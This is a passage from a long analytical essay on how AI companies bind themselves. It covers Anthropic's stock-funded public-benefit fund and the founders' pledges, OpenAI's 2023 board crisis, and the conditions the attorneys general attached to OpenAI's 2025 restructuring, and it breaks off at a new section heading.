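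It is unclear whether Anthropic's stockholders approved the transfer. The October announcement made the 5% contribution "subject to stockholder approval." Eight days later, Anthropic wrote in the registration statement for its listing that it had already contributed the shares. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the two documents and found no mention of a vote in the later one. The final prospectus of November 19 also treats the transfer as complete, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese news report. Delaware lets stockholders give approval in writing without a meeting, so a private company can get their consent without announcing it. Anthropic may have done this, but there is no known account of it.

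The final prospectus is clearer about who controls the fund. Anthropic's board decides what the fund pays out until it approves a governance structure for the fund. After that, four managers will decide: Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president) and Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. As co-founders, the first three own a great deal of Anthropic stock. Shah also chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board, so he helps choose the directors who set the fund's rules.

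The transfer also has not yet diluted other stockholders. Anthropic owns the fund, so it still indirectly owns the $70 billion of stock it has earmarked. In the registration statement, which Token Runner quotes, Anthropic explained that the shares "are not considered outstanding for accounting purposes" while its subsidiary holds them. They will dilute other stockholders only when the fund sells them or gives them away.

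### How the fund's stake can grow

In October, Anthropic said its board could add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline. This could mean that each step equals half the original baseline, so the steps come at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times the baseline and so on, and a tenfold rise contains 18 of them. It could also mean that each step is 50% above the previous one, so the steps come at 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 times the baseline and so on, and a tenfold rise contains only five (1.5⁵ is about 7.6 and 1.5⁶ is about 11.4).

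Adding up the percentages gives the fund 41% of the company on the first reading and 15% on the second. Both figures are too high, because each batch of new shares also dilutes the shares that the fund already has. Suppose the fund starts with 4.7% and keeps everything it receives, and Anthropic issues no other shares. After n full steps, its stake is

1 − 0.953 / 1.02ⁿ.

That is about 33% after 18 steps and 14% after five.

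The documents support the reading in which the steps compound, and therefore the lower figure. In the registration statement, Anthropic set each milestone at "50% above the prior share price milestone," starting from the offering price, and the final prospectus kept this rule. The first five milestones are therefore $124.50, $186.75, roughly $280, roughly $420 and roughly $630. A sixth would be about $945, which is more than the $830 the stock would reach if it rose tenfold. A milestone counts as met only if the stock closes above it on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days and the average price over the ten days before any new contribution is also above it. The stock closed at $87.64 on November 23, so it would have to rise 42% to reach the first milestone.

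This test is close to what Schelling recommended, since anybody can look up a closing price. But passing it doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything. At each milestone, the board may contribute up to 2% or nothing at all. At $830 a share, the fund's original shares would be worth about $700 billion and five full additions about $1.6 trillion, so more than two-thirds of the money would depend on decisions the board has not yet made.

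Anthropic compares the arrangement to the escalating stock awards that technology companies often give their executives, and says it is directing that equity to the public instead. The amounts are calculated in a similar way, but an executive who is contractually owed shares at a milestone can sue if the company withholds them, and nobody has a contract like that on behalf of the public.

### The older pledges behind the 20% figure

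Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. Only 5% comes from the new fund. The rest comes from the co-founders' earlier pledges and an older program that matches employees' donations, and the announcement did not give the amount from each.

When they started Anthropic, its seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used the latest private price to value their total holdings at about $99 billion in October. A month later, the pledged shares alone were worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The pledged shares make up about 7.5% of the company, more than the new fund holds.

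None of Anthropic's founders is legally bound to give any of what they pledged. The company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, as Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, and the founders may choose when to give, how much and to whom. American courts sometimes enforce a pledge when a charity has relied on it, but the founders have not named a charity, and the filing would make it hard for one to claim that it had counted on the money. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that one co-founder would soon make a large gift to Trump Accounts, a federal program of investment accounts for children. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, notes that it is unclear whether that gift would count toward the pledged 80%.

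The stock market listing makes the pledges a little easier to monitor. US securities rules require directors and senior officers of listed companies to report gifts of company stock within two business days, so the public will be able to see much of what the best-known founders give. A founder who gave nothing would not risk a lawsuit, though the lack of gifts might be embarrassing.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its employee pledge program. When an employee pledges shares to charity, Anthropic issues matching shares, at three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff, according to Faisal. The company recorded an expense of $541 million for the matching in 2025 and $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 6% of its operating expenses in those nine months. It issued 30.6 million matching shares in the first quarter of 2026 and another 28 million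 after September 30. Together, these shares were worth about $4.9 billion at the offering price.

Anthropic set the terms of the match, so it can presumably change them for future pledges. Changing them for past pledges would be harder, because an employee who had pledged shares in return for a stated match could point to the specific amount they were promised. The employee match is therefore the part of the 20% that someone could most plausibly enforce against the company. Whether an employee can withdraw a pledge is less clear.

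TechCrunch, which Faisal cites, estimates the employees' pledges at about $23 billion and the matches at $53 billion, with the stock at $95. These would be about 4.4% of the company. With the fund's 4.7% and the founders' 7.5%, the total is nearly 17%. Some of the gap arises because Anthropic calculated its figure before issuing new shares in the offering, and the estimate of the employees' pledges may be too low.

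All of these sums rise and fall with the share price. By Faisal's figures, a fall from $95 to $87.64 cut the combined value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the matches by $12 billion within days. Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that the price could fall if charities later sold large amounts of donated stock. Such sales could therefore reduce the value of pledged shares not yet donated.

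### What OpenAI offers and what it asks of governments

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth at many companies, not only AI developers. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the fund would pay its returns directly to people, including those who own no investments. Altman has also talked to lawmakers of both parties about sharing ownership of AI companies with the public.

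OpenAI proposed the fund in a paper on industrial policy, but Pollard and Grantham-Philips report no commitment by the company to put any of its own shares into it. The cost to OpenAI would depend on how the fund got its assets. If the government bought shares at the market price, taxpayers would pay for them and OpenAI would gain a large new investor. If the law required AI companies to hand over shares, their existing stockholders would pay.

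The public can already count on the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company and the grants the Foundation makes from it. The Public Wealth Fund would add to these, but elected governments would have to create it. Altman's talks with lawmakers may make that more likely. They also let OpenAI support a generous policy before anyone has decided what the company would contribute.

A public fund, like a tax, could cover every developer, and the law that created it could give people a legal right to their payments. But it would probably also share a tax's main weakness, which is that it would pay only residents of the country that set it up.

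### How the offers compare with a Windfall Clause

The table sets these offers beside a Windfall Clause of the kind O'Keefe and colleagues proposed.

| | Windfall Clause | Anthropic's fund | Anthropic founders' pledge | OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Profits above a set share of world output | None for the first 5%, then share price milestones | Each founder's own decision | Government action |
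| Size | A rising share of profit | 5% of shares, plus up to 2% at each milestone | 80% of the founders' shares | Not stated |
| Beneficiaries | Set by the contract with the distributor | Undecided | Each founder's choice | Members of the public |
| Who can enforce it | The distributor | No outsider named so far | Nobody | Depends on the law |
| Who can reverse it | The company and the distributor together | Apparently Anthropic, until shares leave the fund | Each founder | The legislature |

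Anthropic's fund can raise money sooner than a Windfall Clause could. The clause would bring in nothing while Anthropic runs at a loss, but the fund can sell shares now because investors are already paying for profits they expect later. Shares also make it harder for the company to avoid payment by delaying profits. If Anthropic spends its earnings on computing power and investors think the spending will pay off, the fund's shares keep their value.

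Whether the fund or the windfall clause would give the public more money depends on how much profit Anthropic makes. This comparison ignores tax and assumes that the company pays out all its profits. At its current stake, the fund would receive 4.7% of them. Under the illustrative windfall function, the company would owe a smaller share until its annual profit reached about $1.5 trillion, and a larger share above that. If the fund's stake had grown to 14%, the fund would receive more than the clause would provide until annual profit reached about $3.6 trillion. The fund would therefore give the public more at any level of profit a company has reached so far, while the clause would give more at the extreme profits it was written for.

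The clause is much stronger on enforcement than Anthropic's fund, because the distributor would be a separate body with a contract and a reason to sue. The fund is a subsidiary of Anthropic and is unlikely to sue its parent. A stockholder with $2 million of listed stock could argue that the directors had failed to balance profit against the public benefit, but stockholders gain when the fund gives away less. The fund is not a charity, so the attorney general does not supervise it. Anthropic is the fund's sole owner and has not disclosed any term that would stop it from taking the shares back.

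The choice of managers also raises Larks's objection that executives who control the giving have one more reason to want to win the race. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which removes the most worrying use. But Token Runner found that promise only in the announcement, not in the registration statement. Direct payments to chosen groups can also have political effects.

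### The case for flexibility, and its limits

Anthropic says it chose an LLC so that it could move between different forms of giving. This is an advantage if AI puts many people out of work. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that an LLC can make payments to individuals that a tax-exempt charity could not. Nobody yet knows which jobs AI will eliminate or how quickly, so a fund that had to name its recipients in 2026 might well choose the wrong ones.

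The LLC also gives Anthropic more freedom to give away little. Like the OpenAI Foundation, the LLC is exempt from the 5% annual payout required of private foundations, which would be about $3.5 billion on $70.3 billion. It also has to disclose less than a foundation does. However, Anthropic can claim a tax deduction only after the shares reach a public charity, so it has some financial reason to pass them on, but no deadline for doing so.

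Mittendorf said that the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future." Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but found it too abstract to judge, and advised Anthropic to support existing effective nonprofits. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and longtime critic of the AI industry, accused the company of seeking public favor while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Anthropic has specified an amount and a purpose for only a few much smaller promises, such as $200 million for AI's effects on work, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for Bay Area charities. Together they equal about 0.6% of the fund's value at the offering price.

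The critics have the stronger argument about control. Uncertainty about AI is a good reason to leave the choice of recipients open, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic must own the fund or why its executives should run it. The company could have given the same shares to an independent LLC that was equally free to pay charities or individuals and whose managers held no Anthropic stock. It could also have made the 2% additions automatic, since the price test already guards against a brief spike.

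Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, said the announcement helped investors "know what they're buying." That would have made it a good time to make the additional gifts mandatory. Investors who bought at $83 had been told that Anthropic might give away up to 2% more at each milestone, so they would have had little reason to complain if the prospectus had required it. Anyone who tries to make the gifts mandatory later will have to persuade a company whose stockholders bought their shares on the understanding that the board could refuse.

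## Nonprofit control of OpenAI and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI had a commitment device for who makes decisions about AGI, whereas profit caps and share pledges concern who gets the money from it. From 2019, a nonprofit board controlled the whole company and could dismiss its chief executive. The directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors. They dismissed Altman in November 2023. Within five days he was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

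### The chain of control

*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traces the chain of control through four legal entities. OpenAI, Inc., at the top, was a Delaware nonprofit whose charitable purpose was to develop AI technology that benefits the public. It was the only member of OpenAI GP LLC. That company was the general partner of OpenAI LP, the capped-profit partnership, and managed OpenAI LLC, the subsidiary in which Microsoft held its stake.

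In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business and the limited partners mostly supply money. A majority of the nonprofit's board could therefore run everything beneath it, regardless of the investors' share of the profits. Aprill and colleagues infer from a tax filing that the nonprofit's interest in OpenAI LLC was 50% or less.

OpenAI warned investors in a purple box at the start of their paperwork that the duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. In the subsidiary's operating agreement, it advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation." Investors who signed these terms would have had a weak case for complaining that the board put safety ahead of returns. OpenAI also required most directors to have no financial stake in the partnership.

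The directors answered to no shareholders and had only the usual supervision by an attorney general, which Aprill and colleagues describe as remarkably hands-off in Delaware. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call people in this position "self-appointed mission guardians." They find only one earlier company where such guardians could override investors, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's under Unilever's ownership, and they judge that arrangement a failure. They object to letting people whom investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up. At OpenAI, the guardians had less power in practice than their legal documents suggested.

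### How the directors came to act

In 2019 the nonprofit had eight directors, three of whom worked for OpenAI: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six. Those three still served, alongside Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* from October 2025, Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. This became feasible only after several directors left and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly to Altman. The nonprofit's power over its chief executive therefore depended partly on which directors happened to have left.

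At the outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. Sutskever did not check the accusations with the other people the memo named, and said he had not thought to do so. He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

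Toner's place on the board was also in dispute. In October 2023 she published a paper that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. He considered this close to inappropriate for a director, discussed her possible departure with Altman, and at one point supported it. A month later he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

Sutskever's evidence calls for some caution because he still owned a stake in OpenAI that had grown more valuable since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. These interests might have encouraged him to find fault with the directors' process. But he also confirmed under oath that he had wanted Altman dismissed, which did little to help OpenAI.

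### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, all four other directors voted to dismiss Altman, according to *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (Piedmont Exedra, 2026), a report from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. They also removed Brockman from the board and named Murati interim chief executive. Brockman quit the company that afternoon. In their public statement, the directors said, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their oversight (OpenAI, 2023).

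Microsoft had no warning of the dismissal. Nadella testified that he could not get specific reasons from the directors and called the affair "amateur city" (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*). By Saturday he had lawyers preparing papers for a new company that could hire OpenAI's staff.

Murati was trying to bring Altman back, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, according to iFeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). The directors also briefly discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would go against its mission, Toner answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission.

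Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to join them there unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman returned. They said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for all OpenAI staff. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed (The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023)). Sutskever signed too and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.

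The directors agreed on November 21 to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Microsoft gained a nonvoting board observer. Taylor testified that the outgoing directors had technically appointed the new ones. But Luciano-Adams reports that Nadella acknowledged messages in which he vetoed some candidates and approved others.

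### What the directors could not make stick

The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive without asking investors, appoint a replacement and stay in office. No court overturned their decision. But they could not have legally forced the staff to keep working for them, and California voids nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

Employees had a great deal of money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging a sale of existing shares that valued the company at $86 billion, and The Information reported on November 18 that the dismissal had put the sale in jeopardy. Aprill and colleagues comment that the employees' letter might have meant more if its signatories had not been hoping to profit from their shares. An investor may also have encouraged them. One writer in Fortune (2023) understood that an unnamed venture capital firm had helped draft the letter.

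Some people signed the letter for reasons other than money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever said he had not worried about losing his equity. The number of signatures can't show how many people shared Campbell's concern and how many were thinking about the share sale.

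OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power. Microsoft had built OpenAI's supercomputers, invested billions of dollars in the company and obtained a license to its technology. If OpenAI's staff moved to Microsoft, Microsoft would have the people, the computers and the right to continue their work. Nadella told the jury that OpenAI's technology would not simply have disappeared if the company had imploded.

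Microsoft and OpenAI depended on each other. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce computing resources from its own AI teams. Microsoft needed OpenAI's researchers to benefit from that choice. Nadella therefore had a strong reason to keep them together, whether at OpenAI or at Microsoft, and little reason to help the directors wait out the revolt.

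Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat to quit credible. Without it, anyone who quit would have had to give up their OpenAI shares without knowing where they would work or how many colleagues would follow. The American Bazaar reports testimony that Microsoft expected to spend nearly $25 billion to hire Altman and his colleagues, or about $32 million each if all 770 employees had moved. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors and made the threat of mass departure much more believable.

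Microsoft's offer to hire everyone also changed what the directors could achieve by holding out. If employees had scattered, the directors might have kept a smaller and more cautious OpenAI. After the offer, the likely alternative to Altman's return was that the same people would do much the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them. Toner was right that the directors owed their duty to the mission, not to the company's survival. But destroying OpenAI would not have stopped its research, so a director who cared only about the mission could still have concluded that bringing Altman back was the lesser harm. Sutskever feared the instability would destroy OpenAI and described his change of mind as "a Hail Mary."

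*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, calls this a "superstakeholder" problem. AI startups need scarce talent and the resources of large technology companies, so a rule that restrains only stockholders misses others who can do just as much to push a company away from its mission. OpenAI's founders had protected the board against investors' votes and lawsuits, but not against employees and a supplier who could leave together.

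### The outside review

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the report itself (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024).

According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust led to Altman's dismissal, and that the former directors' public statement accurately described their decision and reasons. It found that they had not acted because they were worried about unsafe or insecure products, the speed of OpenAI's work, its financial position, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. They had believed the dismissal would ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. WilmerHale criticized them for acting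 hastily, without warning key stakeholders, completing a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It concluded that they had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

That last finding clears Altman of less than it might seem to, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing compels it to. WilmerHale's list of things that did not cause the dismissal leaves out what Altman told the board, which was the directors' main complaint. WilmerHale's finding that the directors' statement gave their true reasons does not establish whether Altman had misled them.

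The review was extensive, but the committee that commissioned it belonged to a board that had taken office as part of the deal to bring Altman back. OpenAI released only a summary, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence. The same day, OpenAI announced that Altman would rejoin the board, along with three new directors from business and philanthropy. It also promised a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a board committee on its mission and strategy.

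### Whether nonprofit control failed

If the dismissal was only about candor, it provides little evidence about whether a nonprofit board can put safety ahead of profit. Toner wrote soon afterwards that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, not about slowing its work. The directors did not order OpenAI to cancel a product or turn down an investment, so nobody had to choose openly between the mission and profit.

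A board can't protect the mission, however, if it doesn't know what the company is doing. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. She said that she and her colleagues doubted they could trust what Altman told them (Piedmont Exedra). At least one alleged lie was about safety. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Schizer, Musk's paid expert witness, said no board should accept such conduct, even if the model proved safe.

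The directors had weaker evidence at the time than this testimony might suggest. Sutskever's memo covered what appears to be the same episode, but he had heard about it from Murati and later admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety review. He concluded that secondhand information calls for further investigation. Candor was relevant to the mission, but the directors had not investigated enough to prove their case.

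That failure supports a more forgiving view of nonprofit control, in which the legal arrangement worked but the directors lost because they handled the dismissal badly. They could have questioned more witnesses, warned Microsoft, chosen an interim chief executive who supported the decision, and given the staff some examples of why they dismissed Altman. Sutskever seriously misjudged the employees, whom he had not expected to feel strongly either way. The directors had a reason for secrecy beforehand, since Sutskever believed Altman would use any warning to stop them, but that doesn't explain why they said so little once Altman was gone.

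A better explanation might have won over some staff, but it probably would not have been enough. Sutskever and Murati knew the complaints against Altman better than almost anyone, yet both eventually worked for his return because they feared OpenAI would fall apart. In her trial testimony, Murati still described Altman as sometimes deceptive (The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos distrust*). If they could believe the complaints and still want him back, so could hundreds of employees who knew less and had shares to sell.

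The evidence best supports the view that nonprofit control failed in practice. The directors could remove Altman, but they couldn't keep him out once his supporters could take the company's work elsewhere. A decision to withhold a profitable model might have met even stronger resistance, because it would have cost employees and Microsoft more money. The directors' best hope would be to point to a specific danger, which may be easier to explain than a pattern of dishonesty and might persuade employees such as Campbell to side with them.

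In May 2025, Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* said a future nonprofit board could in theory dismiss OpenAI's leaders again, but Altman now had the board much more tightly under his control. Axios did not show how each director would vote, so its claim about Altman's control is a judgment about the directors themselves, not their legal powers. But the kind of people chosen as directors had changed, and Campbell worried that the new ones lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. Nadella told the jury that he had proposed mostly general business leaders because he did not think safety was the challenge.

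## The conditions attached to OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

On December 27, 2024, thirteen months after Altman's return, OpenAI announced a plan to end nonprofit control. Not For Private Gain quotes the plan, under which a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit's minority shareholding would have been its only say over the company. In October 2025 OpenAI instead completed a restructuring that kept the nonprofit in control, on conditions OpenAI had negotiated with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

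### How the plan changed

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review on October 9, 2024, after news of the plan got out. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), state law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case everyone alive. Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

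Former employees objected in an open letter in April 2025, and so did EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations. They worried, among other things, that the plan would leave almost nothing for the attorneys general to supervise, since they oversee charities and not public benefit corporations. Only stockholders could have sued if the company later disregarded its mission, and they might well have profited from its doing so.

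On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the decision to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI (2025) still told Bonta in a letter that it was fully meeting its legal obligations and that many of the arguments in a petition against it failed when the facts were presented fairly.

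In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer group Public Citizen urged both states to reject the new plan, arguing that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, with the nonprofit in control only formally. The five days after Altman's dismissal lend that complaint some support.

Jennings and Bonta had leverage because OpenAI was short of time. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt if OpenAI did not restructure. A lawsuit by either state could have delayed the deal for months. The states lost that leverage when the restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, and what they could demand afterwards depended mostly on what OpenAI had already agreed to in writing.

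### Control through a special share class

California Attorney General Rob Bonta set out his conditions in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) dated October 27. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day on largely the same terms. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in all.

The Foundation controls the company through Class N common stock, which is separate from the ordinary shares that make up its 26% stake. As long as it holds Class N stock, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The Foundation could therefore sell its whole financial stake and still choose the board, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, an opinion piece written with Orson Aguilar.

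The company also needs the Foundation's written approval for a short list of major steps, including changing the company's mission, selling the business, issuing more Class N stock and, with limited exceptions, giving other shares a vote on directors. The nonprofit has considerably less power than it had under the old partnership, when it could manage everything the business did. It now picks the people who manage the business and can veto some of their decisions.

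Other stockholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain found in the company's certificate of incorporation that a two-thirds vote of stockholders is enough, although they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Suppose each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its fraction f of the shares against a removal. The share of the remaining votes that the others need is then

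(2/3) / (1 − f).

Because the Foundation held 26% after the restructuring, the other shareholders would need 90% of the remaining votes to remove a director over its objection. Microsoft held 27%, so they could not do this without its support. The Foundation would also choose the replacement. Still, a director who wanted to put the mission ahead of returns would know that investors had a way to remove them.

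The larger weakness is that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so when the Foundation decides whether to keep or remove the company's directors, most of those voting are deciding about themselves. If these nine are loyal mainly to the business, the main effect of Class N stock is to protect them from large investors. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such powers as a defense against a hostile takeover by Musk. The powers could still serve the mission, but a board might want them for unrelated reasons.

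### Considering only the mission

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation overrides a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance interests when directors deal with safety and security. On those issues, they may consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns.

On paper, this is the strictest rule that any developer's board discussed so far has accepted. Not For Private Gain called it the most important of the concessions. It also protects directors, because an investor who lost money when the board delayed a dangerous model could hardly complain that it had ignored profit.

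The rule's scope is unclear because, as Bracy notes, the certificate does not define safety and security decisions. Delaying a model because it might help someone build a weapon would obviously qualify, but lobbying against a safety law or signing a contract with the Pentagon may not. Directors who wanted to weigh profit could also describe a decision as a commercial one with some safety consequences.

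Even where the rule clearly applies, the directors must decide what the mission requires. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely believe, without considering the share price, that releasing a medical model six months earlier would save more lives than the extra testing. A court would have trouble distinguishing this director from one motivated mainly by the share price.

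### The committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee predates the restructuring. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published that September, that the committee would become an independent committee of the board under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. The committee had four members when the Associated Press interviewed Kolter about its new importance. Kolter said its concerns extended beyond existential ones to "the entire swath of safety and security issues" (Fortune (2025)).

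The agreements keep the committee inside the Foundation. It can require the company to take precautions, up to halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company and the Foundation must sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over safety and security matters. The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

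The committee's powers are clearer for releases than for earlier stages of a model's development. Under the California memorandum, it oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment," so it can presumably order precautions during training. But the details are in a board resolution of September 15, 2024, and in the contract with the company, and OpenAI has published neither.

Another weakness is that Kolter's right to safety information covers only what the company's board receives. If engineers or executives don't tell the board about a problem, the right doesn't help him learn of it. The nonprofit's directors had the same difficulty in 2023, despite their full legal control.

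### Independent directors and public reporting

Within a year of the restructuring, the Foundation had to have one director besides Kolter who did not serve on the company's board. A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, which rules out employees and anyone with a relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who meets that test.

The remaining conditions mostly help the attorneys general monitor the company and the Foundation. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Its senior executives must be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission committee must be available to meet them twice a year. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their two sets of duties, which the company's chief compliance officer and outside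 lawyers deliver together.

California also requires the company to publish the Charter, and Delaware's conditions include that it use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. So OpenAI would risk a dispute with two attorneys general if it removed the stop-and-assist clause. Not For Private Gain points out that the clause would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally, and it isn't there.

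### Which conditions can lapse

Most of the conditions can change without a court's approval, and several depend on the Foundation's directors continuing to want them.

| Condition | Who could end or change it | What California's attorney general receives |
|---|---|---|
| Power to appoint and remove the company's directors | The Foundation's board, by giving up Class N stock or agreeing to weaken it | 21 days' notice of a change of control or of weaker Class N rights |
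| The mission in the company's certificate | The company's board and stockholders, with the Foundation's approval | 21 days' notice |
| The rule to consider only the mission on safety | The same parties | No notice that mentions this rule by name |
| The committee's authority | The Foundation's board | Advance notice of material changes, with no set period |
| The committee's contract with the company | The company and the Foundation | A prompt copy of material amendments |
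| A second director who serves only the Foundation | Unclear, since no duration is stated | Nothing specific |
| The memorandum as a whole | The attorney general and the Foundation, together in writing | A veto |

The attorney general is entitled to notice of the change but can't refuse it. The 21 days don't start until the Foundation has supplied all the material facts, and the attorney general can use them to hire experts at the Foundation's expense. To stop the change, though, the attorney general must go to court and argue that it violates the memorandum or the directors' duties as trustees of charitable assets. Dropping the mission-only rule, for instance, would look like a breach, since OpenAI agreed that the certificate contains it.

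California can bring any dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The document sets no fine or other penalty. Its only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit Foundation, so the state would have to pursue the Foundation and rely on it to make the company comply, which it can do only while it still controls the company.

The arrangement also depends on two elected officials and their successors. In the dispute over Dartmouth's golf course, the only office with clear power to object agreed to the change. California's attorney general could likewise agree to a change by signing a termination, and the memorandum gives members of the public no right to stop it.

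### Two directors out of eleven

In July 2026, OpenAI appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards, which did not reduce the overlap between them. Both men run companies that OpenAI presents on its website as customers. The Foundation then added Paul Christiano to its board on September 9, seven weeks before the deadline for a second separate director.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation gave him a seat on the Safety and Security Committee and made him a nonvoting observer on the company's board. He also advises the US government's center for testing AI models, and will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there.

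Christiano's appointment addressed one complaint about the boards that followed Altman's return, that they lacked experience with safety. He is also not an obvious ally of management. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports that he warned AI could soon bring a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

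*OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics of the company, accepts that the appointment met the deadline but suggests it may have been a public relations move during an uproar over safety. Even compliance is open to some argument, because California called for one "current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" meant in office in October 2025, an existing director should have left the company's board, which would have reduced the overlap. Delaware simply asked for two separate directors, and the Foundation has them.

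Kolter and Christiano have two of the 11 votes on the full board, too few to decide a vote on their own. They have more influence on the small committee, where a decision to halt a release would start. But if the other nine directors disliked such a decision, they could vote to narrow the committee's authority after notifying California.

### The Hugging Face incident

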